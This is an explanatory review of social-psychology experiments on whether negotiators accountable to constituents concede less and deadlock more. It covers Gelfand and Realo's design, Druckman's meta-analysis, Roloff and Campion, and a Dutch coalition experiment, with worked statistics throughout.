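# Accountability to constituents and the toughness of negotiators who represent others

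## What does it mean for a negotiator to be accountable to constituents?

In many negotiations, people bargain on behalf of others. Union officials settle wages for their members, diplomats work out treaties for governments, and lawyers and sales agents make deals for clients and firms. Negotiation researchers call such a person a *representative* and the people he or she bargains for the *constituents*. Since the 1960s, social psychologists have run experiments to test whether representatives who must answer to constituents bargain harder than people who answer to nobody, that is, whether they concede less and more often fail to reach a deal.

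Suppose a union official is negotiating a new contract with a factory owner, who wants a different shift system and offers a larger raise in return. The official thinks this is a good bargain, but she has to present it at a members' meeting. Members who dislike the new shifts will ask why she gave way, and they will also vote on whether she keeps her post. A freelance designer negotiating her own fee can accept any deal that suits her without having to explain it to anyone.

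*Accountability* is the expectation of having to justify one's conduct to constituents who will evaluate it and can reward or punish it. This expectation can affect a negotiation before constituents have judged anything. *Surveillance* means that constituents see or hear the negotiation as it happens, whether or not they judge it afterwards. *Hawkish* constituents want a competitive negotiator, while *dovish* constituents want a conciliatory one. Under *outcome accountability*, constituents judge only the result, while under *process accountability* they judge how the representative negotiated. The representative can also be an *AI delegate*, an AI agent that negotiates for a person or firm, called its *principal*. Some negotiation researchers also use "principal" to mean a constituent.

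### How experimenters make someone accountable

In laboratory studies, experimenters usually make a representative accountable in three ways. The constituent controls the representative's reward and evaluates the representative, and the representative has to justify the result. A union official faces all three, since the members decide whether she keeps her post, judge her work, and hear her explain the result at a meeting.

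In *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations*, Gelfand and Realo (1999) varied accountability through the instructions they gave students. Students in the high-accountability condition read that they would negotiate alone and then write a one-page essay explaining and justifying the agreement to their "manager", a fellow student. The manager would read the essay immediately, write an evaluation, and use it to decide how many of the lottery tickets earned in the negotiation the representative would get. Students in the low-accountability condition read that the agreement would be confidential and untraceable to them, that the manager would neither see nor evaluate it, and that the two of them would share the tickets equally.

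The students with little accountability were still representatives, since half of whatever they won went to somebody else. Comparing them with the accountable students therefore comes close to isolating the effect of accountability. Many experimenters instead compare accountable representatives with people who bargain only for themselves. A difference in behaviour could then come from representing a group or from having to answer to it.

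Gelfand and Realo's design also varies the three parts together, so if accountable students concede less, it is unclear whether the essay, the evaluation or the manager's control of the tickets was responsible. Students in the confidential condition also still felt answerable. Before the talks, the students rated, on three nine-point questions, how much their managers would evaluate, scrutinise and demand justification of the deal. The reported averages, 20.3 in the accountable condition and 14.6 in the other, make sense only as sums of the three answers, which could range from 3 to 27. The "unaccountable" students were therefore near the middle of the scale, which means that such experiments compare more accountability with less.

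### How an experiment runs

Druckman (1993), in *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation*, gathered more than 70 published bargaining experiments and found that they followed much the same procedure. Participants receive a background briefing, learn the issues and prepare, negotiate, answer questions about what happened, and then hear the experimenters explain the study. A session seldom takes more than two hours.

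In the experiment by Gelfand and Realo, 102 students formed teams of two, spent ten minutes getting acquainted, and then went to separate rooms. The experimenters told each student that they would represent their teammate. One side bought advertising for a shop called The Gallery and the other sold it for NDC Printing. They had 15 minutes to agree on the discount, the number of colours, the time allowed for paying the bill, and how many people would receive the advertisement. Each issue had five possible settlements, and each student had a private *point schedule*, a chart of what every settlement was worth to their side. The negotiators could talk about their charts but not show them. More points meant more tickets in a lottery for a cash prize.

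The point schedule determines whether the students' negotiation is *distributive*, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses, or *integrative*, meaning that both sides can gain by trading issues they value differently.

Suppose issue 1 is worth up to 400 points to negotiator A and up to 100 to negotiator B, while issue 2 is worth up to 100 to A and up to 400 to B. They can split each issue in any proportion, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

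| Result | Points for A | Points for B | Joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| They split both issues down the middle | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| A takes all of issue 1, B all of issue 2 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| A takes all of issue 1 and also keeps half of issue 2 | 450 | 200 | 650 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The *joint outcome* is the sum of what the two sides earn. If A gets a share x of issue 1 and a share y of issue 2, then A earns 400x + 100y, B earns 100(1 − x) + 400(1 − y), and the joint outcome is 500 + 300(x − y). Each tenth of issue 2 that A keeps lowers the joint outcome by 30 points.

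If refusing to move ends the talks when an even split was on offer, each side loses 250 points. If it ends them when the trade was within reach, each side loses 400. Negotiators who refuse to move can also lose points when they do reach an agreement. Suppose both have reached the even split and then refuse to move from it. A keeps half of issue 2, worth 50 points to A, and so never gets the other half of issue 1, worth 200. B does the same in reverse. Each loses 150 points, and both leave with an agreement and no sign that anything went wrong.

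Stubbornness can also benefit a negotiator. In the third row of the table, A holds on to half of issue 2 and B gives in, which leaves A 50 points better off than under the trade and B 200 worse off. Firmness does harm when it is about the wrong issue, but A is right to be firm about issue 1, since a negotiator who gave way there as readily as on issue 2 would never reach the trade.

By contrast, when two sides negotiate over a single issue worth 500 points to either, every way of dividing it adds up to 500. A refusal to move can reduce the total only if the talks fail. Otherwise, it can only shift points from one side to the other.

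People often treat the first kind of situation as if it were the second. Researchers call this the *fixed-pie perception*, the belief that the other side's interests are directly opposed to one's own on every issue. A constituent who holds it will mainly notice that the representative gave up all of issue 2 in the 400–400 trade. A representative who must write an essay for that constituent therefore has some reason to split every issue evenly instead. The experiments test whether representatives actually behave this way.

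The advertising task that Gelfand and Realo used mixes both kinds of issue. Discount and colours are distributive, worth up to 2,400 and 2,000 points respectively to either side. Billing is worth up to 1,200 points to the buyer and 4,000 to the seller, while circulation is worth up to 4,000 to the buyer and 1,200 to the seller. If the two sides meet in the middle on all four issues, each gets 4,800 points. If they meet in the middle on the distributive issues and each gets everything it wants on the issue it values more, each gets 6,200. The students averaged about 5,800, so most pairs had achieved a good part of the gain from trading within their 15 minutes.

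### What the experimenters measure

A *concession* is a move from one's earlier demand towards the other side's position. Druckman, who calls this yielding, found that experimenters most often measured it and the time the two sides took to settle. Some experimenters measure concessions by the distance between first demand and final settlement. Others ask negotiators how willing they are to compromise, which is weaker evidence because people may misjudge or misreport themselves. Druckman put the results on one scale by converting each into an *effect size r*, a correlation between a condition and a behaviour that runs from 0 (no relation) to 1. A minus sign means that the result went against the prediction, as when people bargaining for themselves were more competitive than representatives.

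Experimenters also record tactics. In a 1981 experiment, Carnevale, Pruitt and Seilheimer looked for threats, commitments to a fixed position and attempts to dominate the other party. In integrative tasks, the joint outcome matters most because it shows how much two people can worsen each other's results while still reaching an agreement.

An *impasse*, or deadlock, is a negotiation that ends without agreement. Impasses are uncommon in the laboratory, partly because many exercises impose heavy losses on anyone who fails to settle and partly because participants want to please the professor or experimenter nearby. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, searched the texts of more than 175 negotiation exercises and found 3,055 uses of words for agreement against 232 of words for impasse. Impasses are much more common outside the laboratory, and the same review cites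 an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations in which 55 per cent ended with no deal. If accountable and unaccountable students both nearly always settle, then, the result is weak evidence about whether accountability causes deadlock among people who are free to walk away. A difference between the two groups is more informative than either group's rate.

### Where the question came from

The idea that group loyalty makes negotiators rigid owes much to the psychologists Robert Blake and Jane Mouton, who worked on disputes between unions and managers. In a lecture, *From Industrial Warfare to Collaboration*, Blake (1961) described a company president who had just come through a strike. Although the firm had lost several contracts, the president told him "We won!" and added that the strikers had crawled back on their bellies. The union's president said that they had lost and would build up strength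 for next time. When Blake asked what the real problem had been, neither man knew.

Blake and Mouton ran 30 experiments with about 1,000 adults from industrial organisations. Each group worked together for 10 to 13 hours and then devised its own solution to a problem that a rival group was also solving. Representatives of the two groups met to decide which solution was better. Blake reported that deadlock was the most likely result. The representatives were supposed to judge objectively, but they rarely did so when it meant their own group would lose. He attributed this to loyalty and to fear of being labelled a traitor for giving in to the adversary. A representative who beat the adversary would be a hero, but deadlock was enough to avoid being a traitor. When an impartial judge then took over, he usually picked a winner without much hesitation, so the problems themselves were not too hard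 to decide.

Blake and Mouton deliberately chose a contest that one side had to lose because they wanted to see the conflict at its most extreme. The representatives had nothing to trade and no halfway point to settle on, so they could give way only by declaring their own group's work inferior. In a wage negotiation, by contrast, a union can accept 3 per cent instead of 4. Druckman made the broader complaint that the experiments had not separated representing a group from other things that can harden a negotiator, including the way people prepare, the all-or-nothing problem and the attitude they bring to the talks. He went on to test the loyalty claim by pooling the published experiments.

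J. S. Adams proposed a more general model in 1976. As Gelfand and Realo summarise it, the model starts from conflicts between roles inside organisations. Company negotiators, recruiters and sales agents belong to an organisation but work at its edge, dealing with outsiders, so people on both sides try to influence them. Adams called this a *boundary role*. Druckman (1977), in *Boundary Role Conflict*, divided the job into watching for signs that the other side is moving and watching for signs of what one's own side prefers. A union official can do the first across the table, but her members are usually somewhere else, so she has to work out what they would accept from what they told her beforehand. Blake advised going back to the members often during the talks, so that the group's position shifts along with the negotiator's, and not keeping the package private until every detail is settled.

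## Did accountable representatives concede less and deadlock more in the experiments?

Most of the early evidence that accountability makes negotiators tougher comes from four distributive bargaining experiments by Charles Gruder (1971), Richard Klimoski (1972), A. A. Benton (1972), and Klimoski and Ash (1974). Gelfand and Realo report that accountability made negotiators more reluctant to concede in all four. Later experimenters also counted deadlocks.

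### Concessions

Gruder (1971), in *Relationships with opponent and partner in mixed-motive bargaining*, compared accountable with unaccountable bargainers in a study of 96 people. He also varied whether the opponent bargained fairly or exploitatively. Accountable bargainers yielded less, and Druckman puts the difference at r = .24 on one measure and .34 on another. The opponent's conduct had a stronger effect (r = .54). Squaring these correlations shows that accountability was associated with between 6 and 12 per cent of the variation in behaviour, and the opponent's conduct with 29 per cent.

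Klimoski compared negotiators whose constituents would evaluate their performance with negotiators who faced no evaluation. Those who expected an evaluation conceded less, but the difference was small (r = .16, or about 2.5 per cent of the variation).

In Benton's two-page paper in the proceedings of a psychology convention, accountable representatives negotiated for longer than unaccountable ones, rejected more offers and made fewer concessions. Their settlements were also more unequal. If accountability had made both negotiators in a pair equally stubborn, one would expect them to settle near the middle or not at all. The unequal settlements suggest that in some pairs one representative held out and the other gave way.

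The table lists the statistics Druckman took from these experiments. The F ratio compares the gap between conditions with the differences among people in the same condition. Degrees of freedom (df) rise with the number of participants. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large.

| Experiment | Statistic | r | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruder, measured with F | F = 5.30, 88 df | .24 | 2% |
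| Gruder, measured with chi-square | 11.21, 96 people | .34 | 0.1% |
| Klimoski | F = 4.68, 184 df | .16 | 3% |
| Benton | F = 2.95, 40 df | .26 | 9% |

Researchers usually count a difference as statistically significant when chance would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. With 40 degrees of freedom, this requires an F of about 4.08, so Benton's 2.95 is not significant. A more lenient test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction, would halve the probability to just under 5 per cent.

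Even so, Benton's effect is larger than Klimoski's, whose result is significant because he had far more data. If the two had swapped sample sizes, Klimoski's F would have been about 1 and Benton's above 13. If the true effect is the r of .24 that Gruder found, an experiment with about 40 participants will reach significance only about one time in three. Benton's result is therefore weak evidence for the effect, not evidence against it.

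The result of Klimoski and Ash's experiment was in the same direction, but the table omits it because Druckman did not include it in his meta-analysis.

In 1967, Druckman ran a simulation of collective bargaining between labour and management, with eight conditions and 15 replications of each. People who represented an organisation yielded about as much as people who represented themselves (r = .05). Negotiators who had planned their strategy with their own side beforehand resisted compromise more, as did those who scored high on a scale of dogmatism. The representatives had no superiors to answer to, and Druckman had assigned the roles to people with strong views on labour and management, who may have had their own reasons to hold out. The result suggests that representing a group does little to make negotiators tougher if the group will not judge them.

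In a University of Houston thesis, *The influence of conflict of interest, value dissensus, and accountability*, 96 men played members of two factions on a prison committee and met in pairs to divide $40,000 among four programmes for prisoners. The prediction was that highly accountable pairs would find it hardest to reach a balanced compromise, take longest and allocate the least money. The degree of conflict between the two sides' interests had the largest effect, but it made compromise harder only when accountability was high. This suggests that accountability makes negotiators press a conflict of interest they would otherwise let go. However, the experiment had eight conditions, with only six pairs in each.

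O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, later confirmed that people who negotiate alone become more competitive when they are accountable to constituents.

### Deadlocks

A negotiator can concede slowly and still reach a deal, so these results do not by themselves show that accountability causes impasses. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023), in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, argue that most negotiation researchers study the quality of agreements and neglect whether people agree at all. They had participants negotiate with a confederate, who worked for the experimenters and made concessions in a set pattern. Talks were more likely to fail when the confederate conceded little, mainly because participants were getting less and, to a lesser extent, because the confederate broke the norm of returning concessions. Participants also became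 angry and concluded that the confederate did not really want an agreement.

If accountable representatives concede less, they should deadlock more often, even against opponents who are not accountable to anyone. The evidence for this link was weak before 2023. According to Mertes and colleagues, earlier experiments on small concessions and deadlocks had only 16 to 24 people in each condition and gave mixed results.

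Roloff and Campion found in 1987 that accountable bargainers made more extreme first offers, took longer, deadlocked more often and were less satisfied with the outcome. They also thought the other side saw them as less cooperative.

Roloff and Campion also varied *delegated authority*, the power to reach an agreement on the group's behalf. A union official without it, for example, has to take an offer back to her members before she can sign a contract. Authority significantly reduced deadlocks among accountable bargainers, but they still deadlocked more often than bargainers who were not accountable.

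Roloff and Campion found that accountable bargainers with authority reached more deals than those without it, and did so without giving away more of what the group wanted. Their first offers strayed further from the group's target, but their final offers were closer to it. Perhaps a representative who can depart from the group's position early on has more room to explore a settlement, though the experiment does not establish this.

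Personality also made a difference, usually only among accountable bargainers. High *self-monitors*, people who watch how they come across and adjust their behaviour to suit, began closer to the group's position and ended further from it.

Mosterd and Rutte (2000), in *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, found that representatives who negotiated for constituents became more competitive under time pressure and reached an impasse more often. People who negotiated for themselves became less competitive and, as usually happens with a deadline, reached agreement more often.

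Mosterd and Rutte's negotiators played a game with the payoffs of *chicken*. Each player does best by holding firm while the other gives way, but if both hold firm, both get the worst result. A player who expects the other to hold firm should therefore give way. This is a strong reason to settle as a deadline approaches, and the people negotiating for themselves seem to have acted on it.

The most detailed figures on failed talks come from *Accountability and Coalitions* (Bouwman, van Thiel, van Deemen and colleagues, 2017), a classroom experiment with 87 public administration students at a Dutch university. Players A, B and C had five minutes to form a coalition and divide its points. Any two could leave out the third, and a player left alone got nothing. The students played six rounds, changing positions as they went.

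In the accountable groups, each player had a "viewer", another student who watched the talks and received a bonus worth 30 per cent of the player's points. After two minutes, the players reported to their viewers, who could comment for one minute. The players then negotiated for three more minutes. At the end of the round, each viewer gave their player a green or red card, and players lost two points for a red card.

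| Result | Points to share | Rounds without accountability | Rounds with accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three players | 80 | 48 (88.9%) | 22 (36.7%) |
| B and C | 70 | 4 (7.4%) | 15 (25.0%) |
| A and B | 60 | 1 (1.9%) | 9 (15.0%) |
| A and C | 40 | 1 (1.9%) | 10 (16.7%) |
| No deal | 0 | 0 (0%) | 4 (6.7%) |

However the three players divide the 80 points, two of them could get more by leaving out the third. An even split gives each player about 27, for example, but B and C could leave out A and take 35 each. To give no pair a reason to break away, A and B would need at least 60 points between them, A and C at least 40, and B and C at least 70. Those requirements add up to 170 and count every player twice, so the three players would need 85 points in all, 5 more than they have.

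Players without viewers mostly resisted the temptation to shut somebody out, but accountable players usually did not, although their groups earned fewer points as a result. If all 60 accountable rounds had ended in a full coalition, they would have produced 4,800 points instead of 3,750. The four failures to agree account for 320 of the missing 1,050 points, and the coalitions of two for the other 730. Accountability lost groups more points by leading players to shut somebody out than by causing deadlock.

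The evidence on deadlock is weak. Bouwman and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, but their test covers the whole range of coalition outcomes, not failures alone. If four failures fell at random among the 114 rounds, all four would land in the accountable groups about 7 per cent of the time. The rounds were also not independent, since the same students played repeatedly. The fall in full coalitions, from 89 to 37 per cent, is far too large to attribute to chance.

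In the experiment by Bouwman and colleagues, viewers watched, gave advice halfway through, had a stake in the score and could punish the players. Any of these could have changed how the players bargained, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of having to justify a result. The stakes were also tiny, with a box of chocolates for the student with the highest score, and viewers and negotiators swapped roles during the session. Civil servants who answer to the same superior for years may behave differently, though it is hard to say in which direction. The large change in behaviour despite such small penalties suggests that players cared about the viewer's opinion, or simply about doing well in front of somebody.

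Viewers mostly punished low scores. Over the whole session, one more red card went with a score about 91 points lower. Viewers gave red cards to 11.3 per cent of players in full coalitions, 17.3 per cent where two players had made a deal, and 33.3 per cent where nobody had. The odds of a red card were almost four times as high after no deal as after a full coalition, but this estimate rests on at most twelve players, and the plausible range runs from barely any difference to nearly fifteen times. The overall rate that Bouwman and colleagues report, 30.5 per cent, does not fit these three figures, because it could be that high only if most rounds had ended without a deal. The red cards had no measurable effect on a player's score in the next round.

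Mertes and colleagues point out that an impasse is the right outcome when every available deal is worse than the alternative, and that even experienced negotiators often accept such deals because they dislike ending without one. A representative who fears having to explain a bad contract may be better at refusing it. In the coalition game, however, refusing every deal gained nothing, because no one earned points without a deal.

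### Why a representative might refuse a reasonable offer

Representatives may bargain harder because they assume their constituents want a win. Gruder found that representatives thought their constituents cared much more about winning than the representatives themselves did. Benton and Druckman found in 1973 that representatives without instructions bargained much like those told to compete. Representatives may also put their constituents' approval ahead of their constituents' interests. Gelfand and Realo cite a 1978 study by Adelberg and Batson in which people chose a rule for allocating help. Accountable representatives more often chose the rule they thought would please their constituents over the rule that would help them most.

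Another explanation is that a concession is harder to defend than a refusal. A union official who accepts a 3 per cent raise after asking for 5 has to explain the missing 2 per cent. If she refuses and the talks collapse, she can blame the employer, and her members may never learn what deal they could have had. Druckman's comparison of the experiments fits this explanation, as he suggests that representatives yield less when there is no obvious settlement. An even split is easy to justify to constituents, but a representative who settles at an arbitrary point has to explain why she stopped there.

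These explanations make different predictions. If representatives are tough because they assume that constituents want a win, they should relax once they learn that their constituents want a compromise. If they are tough because concessions are hard to defend, they should relax when they have a good reason to offer for the deal, whatever the constituents wanted at the start. Roloff and Campion's results fit both explanations. Accountable bargainers with authority to sign still deadlocked more often, perhaps because they had to explain the deal even though they didn't need permission for it, or perhaps because they went on assuming that the group wanted a win.

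The difficulty of defending concessions would also explain why Mosterd and Rutte's representatives became more competitive under time pressure. In a hypothetical game of chicken, each player gets 3 points if both give way. If only one gives way, that player gets 2 and the other gets 4. If both hold firm, both get nothing. Someone bargaining for herself expects to do better by holding firm only if she thinks the other side is more than two-thirds likely to give way.

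Now suppose she represents a group, and its reproach for giving way feels like a loss of 1.5 points. If nobody blames her for a deadlock, she does better on average by holding firm whenever the other side's chance of giving way is above one sixth. Two representatives who reason this way will often deadlock.

The calculation assumes that constituents forgive a deadlock. If they blame their representative as much for a deadlock as for a concession, the threshold rises to four ninths, which still makes her tougher than someone bargaining for herself. With these payoffs, she becomes more willing to concede than that person only if constituents blame a deadlock more than three times as heavily as a concession. The Dutch viewers gave red cards more readily for no deal than for any kind of agreement, yet only groups with viewers ever failed to agree.

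## How large is the effect when the experiments are pooled?

The correlations Druckman took from the early experiments range from .05 in his own simulation to .34 on one of Gruder's measures. To estimate the typical size of the effect, he combined the experiments in a *meta-analysis*, a statistical summary of many studies of similar questions. He circulated it as a working paper in 1993 and published a revised version in 1994.

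Druckman wanted to test a claim that Blake and Mouton repeated in 1989, that belonging to a group has a vast influence on how people behave. If they were right, experiments on representing a group should show larger effects than experiments on other factors, such as deadlines or the opponent's tactics. He therefore sorted the experiments into eight categories by what the experimenters had varied and averaged the effects in each.

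### From test statistics to an average

Experimenters measure concessions in points, dollars or positions on a scale, so nobody can average their raw results. Most of them report an F ratio, however, and anyone can convert an F ratio for two conditions into a correlation:

r = √(F / (F + df))

Klimoski reported F = 4.68 with 184 degrees of freedom. Dividing 4.68 by the sum of the two numbers, 188.68, gives .0248, and the square root of that is r = .16. For a chi-square, the formula is √(χ² / number of people), so Gruder's chi-square of 11.21 from 96 people gives r = .34. These formulas give only the size of r, so Druckman added any minus sign himself. When an experimenter used several measures, Druckman averaged them first so that no study counted more than once in a comparison.

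To check whether an average could be due to chance, he used Stouffer's method. It converts each probability into a z score, the number of standard deviations from zero at which a result that extreme would lie on a normal curve. The combined score is

Z = (sum of the z scores) / √N

where N is the number of studies. The z scores for Klimoski, Gruder and Benton are about 2.15, 2.26 and 1.68. They add up to 6.09, and dividing by √3 gives 3.5. Chance alone would produce a combined score that high only about twice in 10,000 tries, even though Benton's result was not significant by the usual two-sided test.

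Experimenters may leave disappointing results unpublished, which statisticians call the *file-drawer problem*. The *fail-safe N* is the number of missing studies with no effect that would make the combined result non-significant. At the 1 per cent level, it is

fail-safe N = (sum of the z scores / 2.33)² − N

It would take about four missing studies to overturn the result of the same three experiments. Druckman calculated that it would take more than 50 for each of his three most secure variables, which did not include representation.

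The fail-safe N assumes that the missing studies found no effect on average. Adding one missing study with a z score of −2 would lower the three experiments' combined z score from 3.5 to 2.0, which is below the 1 per cent threshold. A large fail-safe N shows only that the effect is probably not zero, and the effect may still be small.

### The 1993 figures

The table gives the averages that Druckman reported in the working paper for some of his variables.

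| What the experimenters varied | Conditions they compared | Average r for yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiator's orientation | Competitive or cooperative view of the talks | .39 |
| Preparation before the talks | Planning a strategy or studying the issues | .39 |
| Visibility | Audience present or private talks | .28 |
| Representation | Bargaining for a group or for oneself | .24 |
| Size of the issues | Large or small issues | .13 |

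Time pressure, the opponent's strategy and the initial distance between the two sides came close behind orientation and preparation. Representation ranked seventh out of eight.

If 100 representatives and 100 people bargaining for themselves were ranked by how little they conceded, an r of .24 would correspond to 62 representatives and 38 people bargaining for themselves in the tougher half. An r of .39 would make the split about 70 to 30. If representing a group made no difference, the split would be about 50 to 50. For comparison, Druckman cites a meta-analysis of flight simulator training with an average of .26 and one of mental practice (rehearsing a skill in one's head) with an average of .48.

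Representation also had the weakest effect on how long negotiators took to agree, at .26, compared with .43 for time pressure. The time measure is hard to interpret because accountable people commonly take longer over other kinds of decisions too. For example, a union official who knows she must explain a contract may read it twice without demanding more from the employer.

Gelfand and Realo described the earlier research as consistently showing that accountability makes negotiators competitive. This is compatible with the modest average of .24, because only one of the roughly dozen comparisons in that average was negative, but most of the positive effects were moderate or small.

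The negative result came from Ben-Yoav and Pruitt (1984), where accountable negotiators yielded more when they had reason to cooperate with the other side (r = −.46). Druckman reported the average with and without that study. Leaving it out raises the average to .30 and moves representation up to sixth place, just above visibility. The higher average comes from experiments that leave out the conditions that reverse the effect, so it is a poor guide to accountability in general.

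The smallest experiments also tended to find the largest effects. The three with 20 or fewer degrees of freedom found correlations of .53, .44 and .39, while the two with more than 100 found .16 and .05. With 20 degrees of freedom, an r must reach about .42 to be significant, so a small experiment that finds an effect of .24 is not significant and may never be published.

Druckman's averages weight every study equally, regardless of size. Weighting the eleven non-negative results by their degrees of freedom lowers their average from about .30 to .24, and including Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's study would lower it further. The true average for representation in these experiments may therefore be below .24.

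Druckman had argued since his doctoral dissertation that representing a group matters less than Blake and Mouton believed, and he was an author of six of the eleven non-negative comparisons. But his experiments found larger effects on average, about .33 compared with .28 for the other five. He told Walker in an interview in *Justice, Turning Points, and Bridging Research and Practice* (2016) that pooling eighty studies had more or less confirmed his dissertation, in which the situation and the negotiator's attitudes mattered more than the role of representative.

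### What changed in the published version

The 1993 category for representation combined several kinds of comparison. Klimoski, Gruder and Benton compared accountable with unaccountable negotiators, as did Benton and Druckman in 1973. Other experimenters compared people representing a team with people representing themselves. Hermann and Kogan (1968) compared delegates with group leaders, and Vidmar (1971) compared negotiating groups with groups that only discussed the problem.

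In the 1994 version, Druckman treated accountability and representation as separate variables, for a total of nine. Orientation, preparation, time pressure and initial distance had the strongest effects. The opponent's concession strategy, representation and accountability had significantly weaker effects, and visibility and the size of the issues had the weakest. The .24 comes from the working paper's mixed category, so it is not the published figure for either representation or accountability.

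The experiments listed in 1993 allow a rough estimate for accountability. The four comparisons of accountable and unaccountable negotiators average .26. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt also studied accountability, and adding their −.46 reduces the average to .11. With only five studies, a single result in the opposite direction can more than halve the estimate. This rough figure is also not the published one.

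The order of the variables was not very stable. Visibility ranked above representation in 1993 but was in the weakest group in 1994. Druckman warned that each category had too few studies for his tests to determine whether two averages really differed. The evidence supports a broad division between strong and weak variables better than any exact ranking.

Druckman also found in 1994 that strong pressure on representatives to be accountable did not increase the size of the effects. This is surprising if negotiators are tough because they fear their constituents' judgement, since more fear should make them tougher. Perhaps even mild accountability is enough to make people cautious. The students whom Gelfand and Realo told that nobody would evaluate them still felt partly answerable, so adding pressure in the laboratory may change less than experimenters intend.

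### Why some experiments found stronger effects

Druckman compared the experiments on representation that had found the strongest effects with those that had found the weakest. Druckman, Solomon and Zechmeister (1972) and Hermann and Kogan found the strongest. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's study and Druckman's simulation of 1967 were at the other end. He concluded that representatives yield less under four conditions:

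- Their teammates are in the room.
- They answer to superiors in a hierarchy.
- They approach the talks competitively.
- There is no obvious compromise that would satisfy both their own side and the other.

In Druckman, Solomon and Zechmeister's experiments, teammates were present while the representatives bargained. Hermann and Kogan's delegates answered to leaders, but the negotiators in Druckman's simulation had no superiors. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's representatives approached the talks cooperatively.

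The case for the last condition is confusing. Druckman attributed the strong effect in Hermann and Kogan's experiment partly to an option that let delegates agree without giving up too much, but he concluded that representatives are tougher when no such option is available. An option like this might reduce concessions and still help people agree, so it would be hard to classify as a cause of toughness.

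These conditions come from comparing a handful of experiments that differed in many other ways, and Druckman presented them as hypotheses for future experiments. The role of hierarchy is especially uncertain. He described hierarchical relationships as combining high accountability with little freedom to decide, but his 1994 finding suggests that more accountability alone does not strengthen the effect, so perhaps the lack of freedom matters more. Roloff and Campion's results are consistent with this, since accountable bargainers deadlocked less often when they had the authority to sign.

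The average can also conceal differences between representatives. Hermann and Kogan's delegates and leaders took about the same time to settle on average (r = −.10), but the delegates' negotiations were either short or long, while the leaders' fell in between. The delegates who took longest were less satisfied with their leaders and less committed to what their own group had decided. A representative who trusts her superiors may settle quickly, while one who does not may keep talking, and these differences cancel out in the average.

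The ranking also understates how much a group can influence its representative. Besides judging the result, constituents often help to plan the strategy and tell the representative what they want, and these two activities correspond to two of the strongest variables. Druckman (1994) found that orientation had a particularly strong effect when constituents or the experimenter communicated it to the bargainers. The effect was .66 in Organ's (1971) experiment, where constituents higher up in a simulated organisation recommended a competitive or cooperative approach just before the talks.

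This partly supports Blake and Mouton's claim. The long preparation and the group's evident wish to win may have made their representatives much more competitive, while simply representing a group had little effect. Similarly, a union official who has spent a week planning a strike with her members differs from a freelance designer in her preparation and her members' wishes, as well as in having to report back.

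### Combining the pressures

Most of the experiments varied two or three things at a time, but Druckman (1993), in *The Situational Levers of Negotiating Flexibility*, tested the effect of many pressures pushing in the same direction. Participants played delegates to an international conference on gases that damage the ozone layer. They were young scientists on a summer programme and trainee diplomats at the Vienna Diplomatic Academy (Druckman, 1992, the working-paper version).

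The conference had four stages, and the delegates read a scenario at each one. Druckman gave one group circumstances that he expected to encourage compromise. In the opening stage, these delegates were advisers who studied the issues, and their positions were not linked to national ideology. In the final stage, they had a deadline, light media coverage and a mediator's proposal. A second group had the opposite circumstances. These delegates were primary representatives who prepared a strategy, and they later faced heavy media coverage with no deadline or mediator's proposal. A third group began under the second group's conditions and ended under the first group's.

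The difference between the fully favourable and fully unfavourable conditions gave an r of .59 for yielding. Druckman compared this with an average of .31 across the 70 comparisons in his meta-analysis. With groups of equal size, an r of .59 is a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations between the two averages, and an r of .31 is a difference of about 0.65. The combined pressures therefore had a little more than twice the effect of a typical single variable.

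The .59 is less than simple addition would predict, since the scenarios included sixteen variables, six of them from the meta-analysis. It also depends heavily on what participants said they would decide, because the simulation relied on a scenario questionnaire. They might have made different concessions to an actual opponent.

Druckman also presented the variables in pairs and asked participants which had affected them more. They thought being an adviser encouraged compromise but did not consider being the primary representative important. Media coverage seemed particularly important to them late in the talks. These judgements are consistent with the weak average effect of representation, though people are often poor judges of what influenced them.

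Accountability outside the laboratory usually comes with other pressures, so the small pooled figure may understate the effect in real negotiations. For example, in the coalition game run by Bouwman, van Deemen and colleagues, viewers could both advise and punish the players, and full coalitions fell from 89 to 37 per cent. On Druckman's scale, that fall is an r of about .54, more than twice the pooled .24. The comparison is loose, because the outcome was a choice of coalition partners rather than yielding on a demand.

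### What the averages leave out

Druckman could use only comparisons between two conditions, because an F ratio for three or more shows that they differ somewhere but not which one produced more concessions. He therefore had to leave out some important experiments. He also averaged the overall effect of each variable, which hides cases where the effect depends on another variable.

Suppose accountability makes negotiators with hawkish constituents tougher (r = .40) and those with dovish constituents more conciliatory (r = −.40). With equal numbers of each kind of experiment, the average is zero, even though accountability affects both groups. If experimenters mostly study hawkish constituents, or leave representatives to guess that their constituents want a win, the average will be positive. The average of .24 therefore depends partly on which situations experimenters chose, and it cannot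 be used to predict how accountability would affect a representative whose constituents want peace.

Druckman's meta-analysis also cannot show how much more often accountable representatives fail to reach a deal. He initially included reaching agreement in his description of compromising behaviour, but his two outcome categories were yielding and the time taken to settle. He dropped any outcome that fewer than four studies had used. Some experiments included failures to agree in the measure of time. Komorita and Barnes (1969), for instance, gave negotiators who had not settled within 12 rounds a score of 13, as if they had agreed one round later.

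The pooled experiments are also old. They date from 1966 to 1991, and nearly all of those on representation from 1967 to 1973. Representatives in a short laboratory simulation cannot lose a job or a reputation, so they may fear their constituents less than real negotiators do. They may also have less reason to care about the long-term relationship with the other side. These two differences would bias the effect in opposite directions.

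### Later reviews

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska and colleagues, 2019) covers a much larger body of evidence, with 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016, found by searching five databases. Most of the experiments concern other tasks, such as auditing, rating employees or choosing products, and the reviewers reported many desirable effects of accountability on decisions and behaviour. Having to justify a judgement can improve it by making an auditor or a negotiator examine the evidence more carefully, but a negotiator can also satisfy her constituents by refusing to make concessions.

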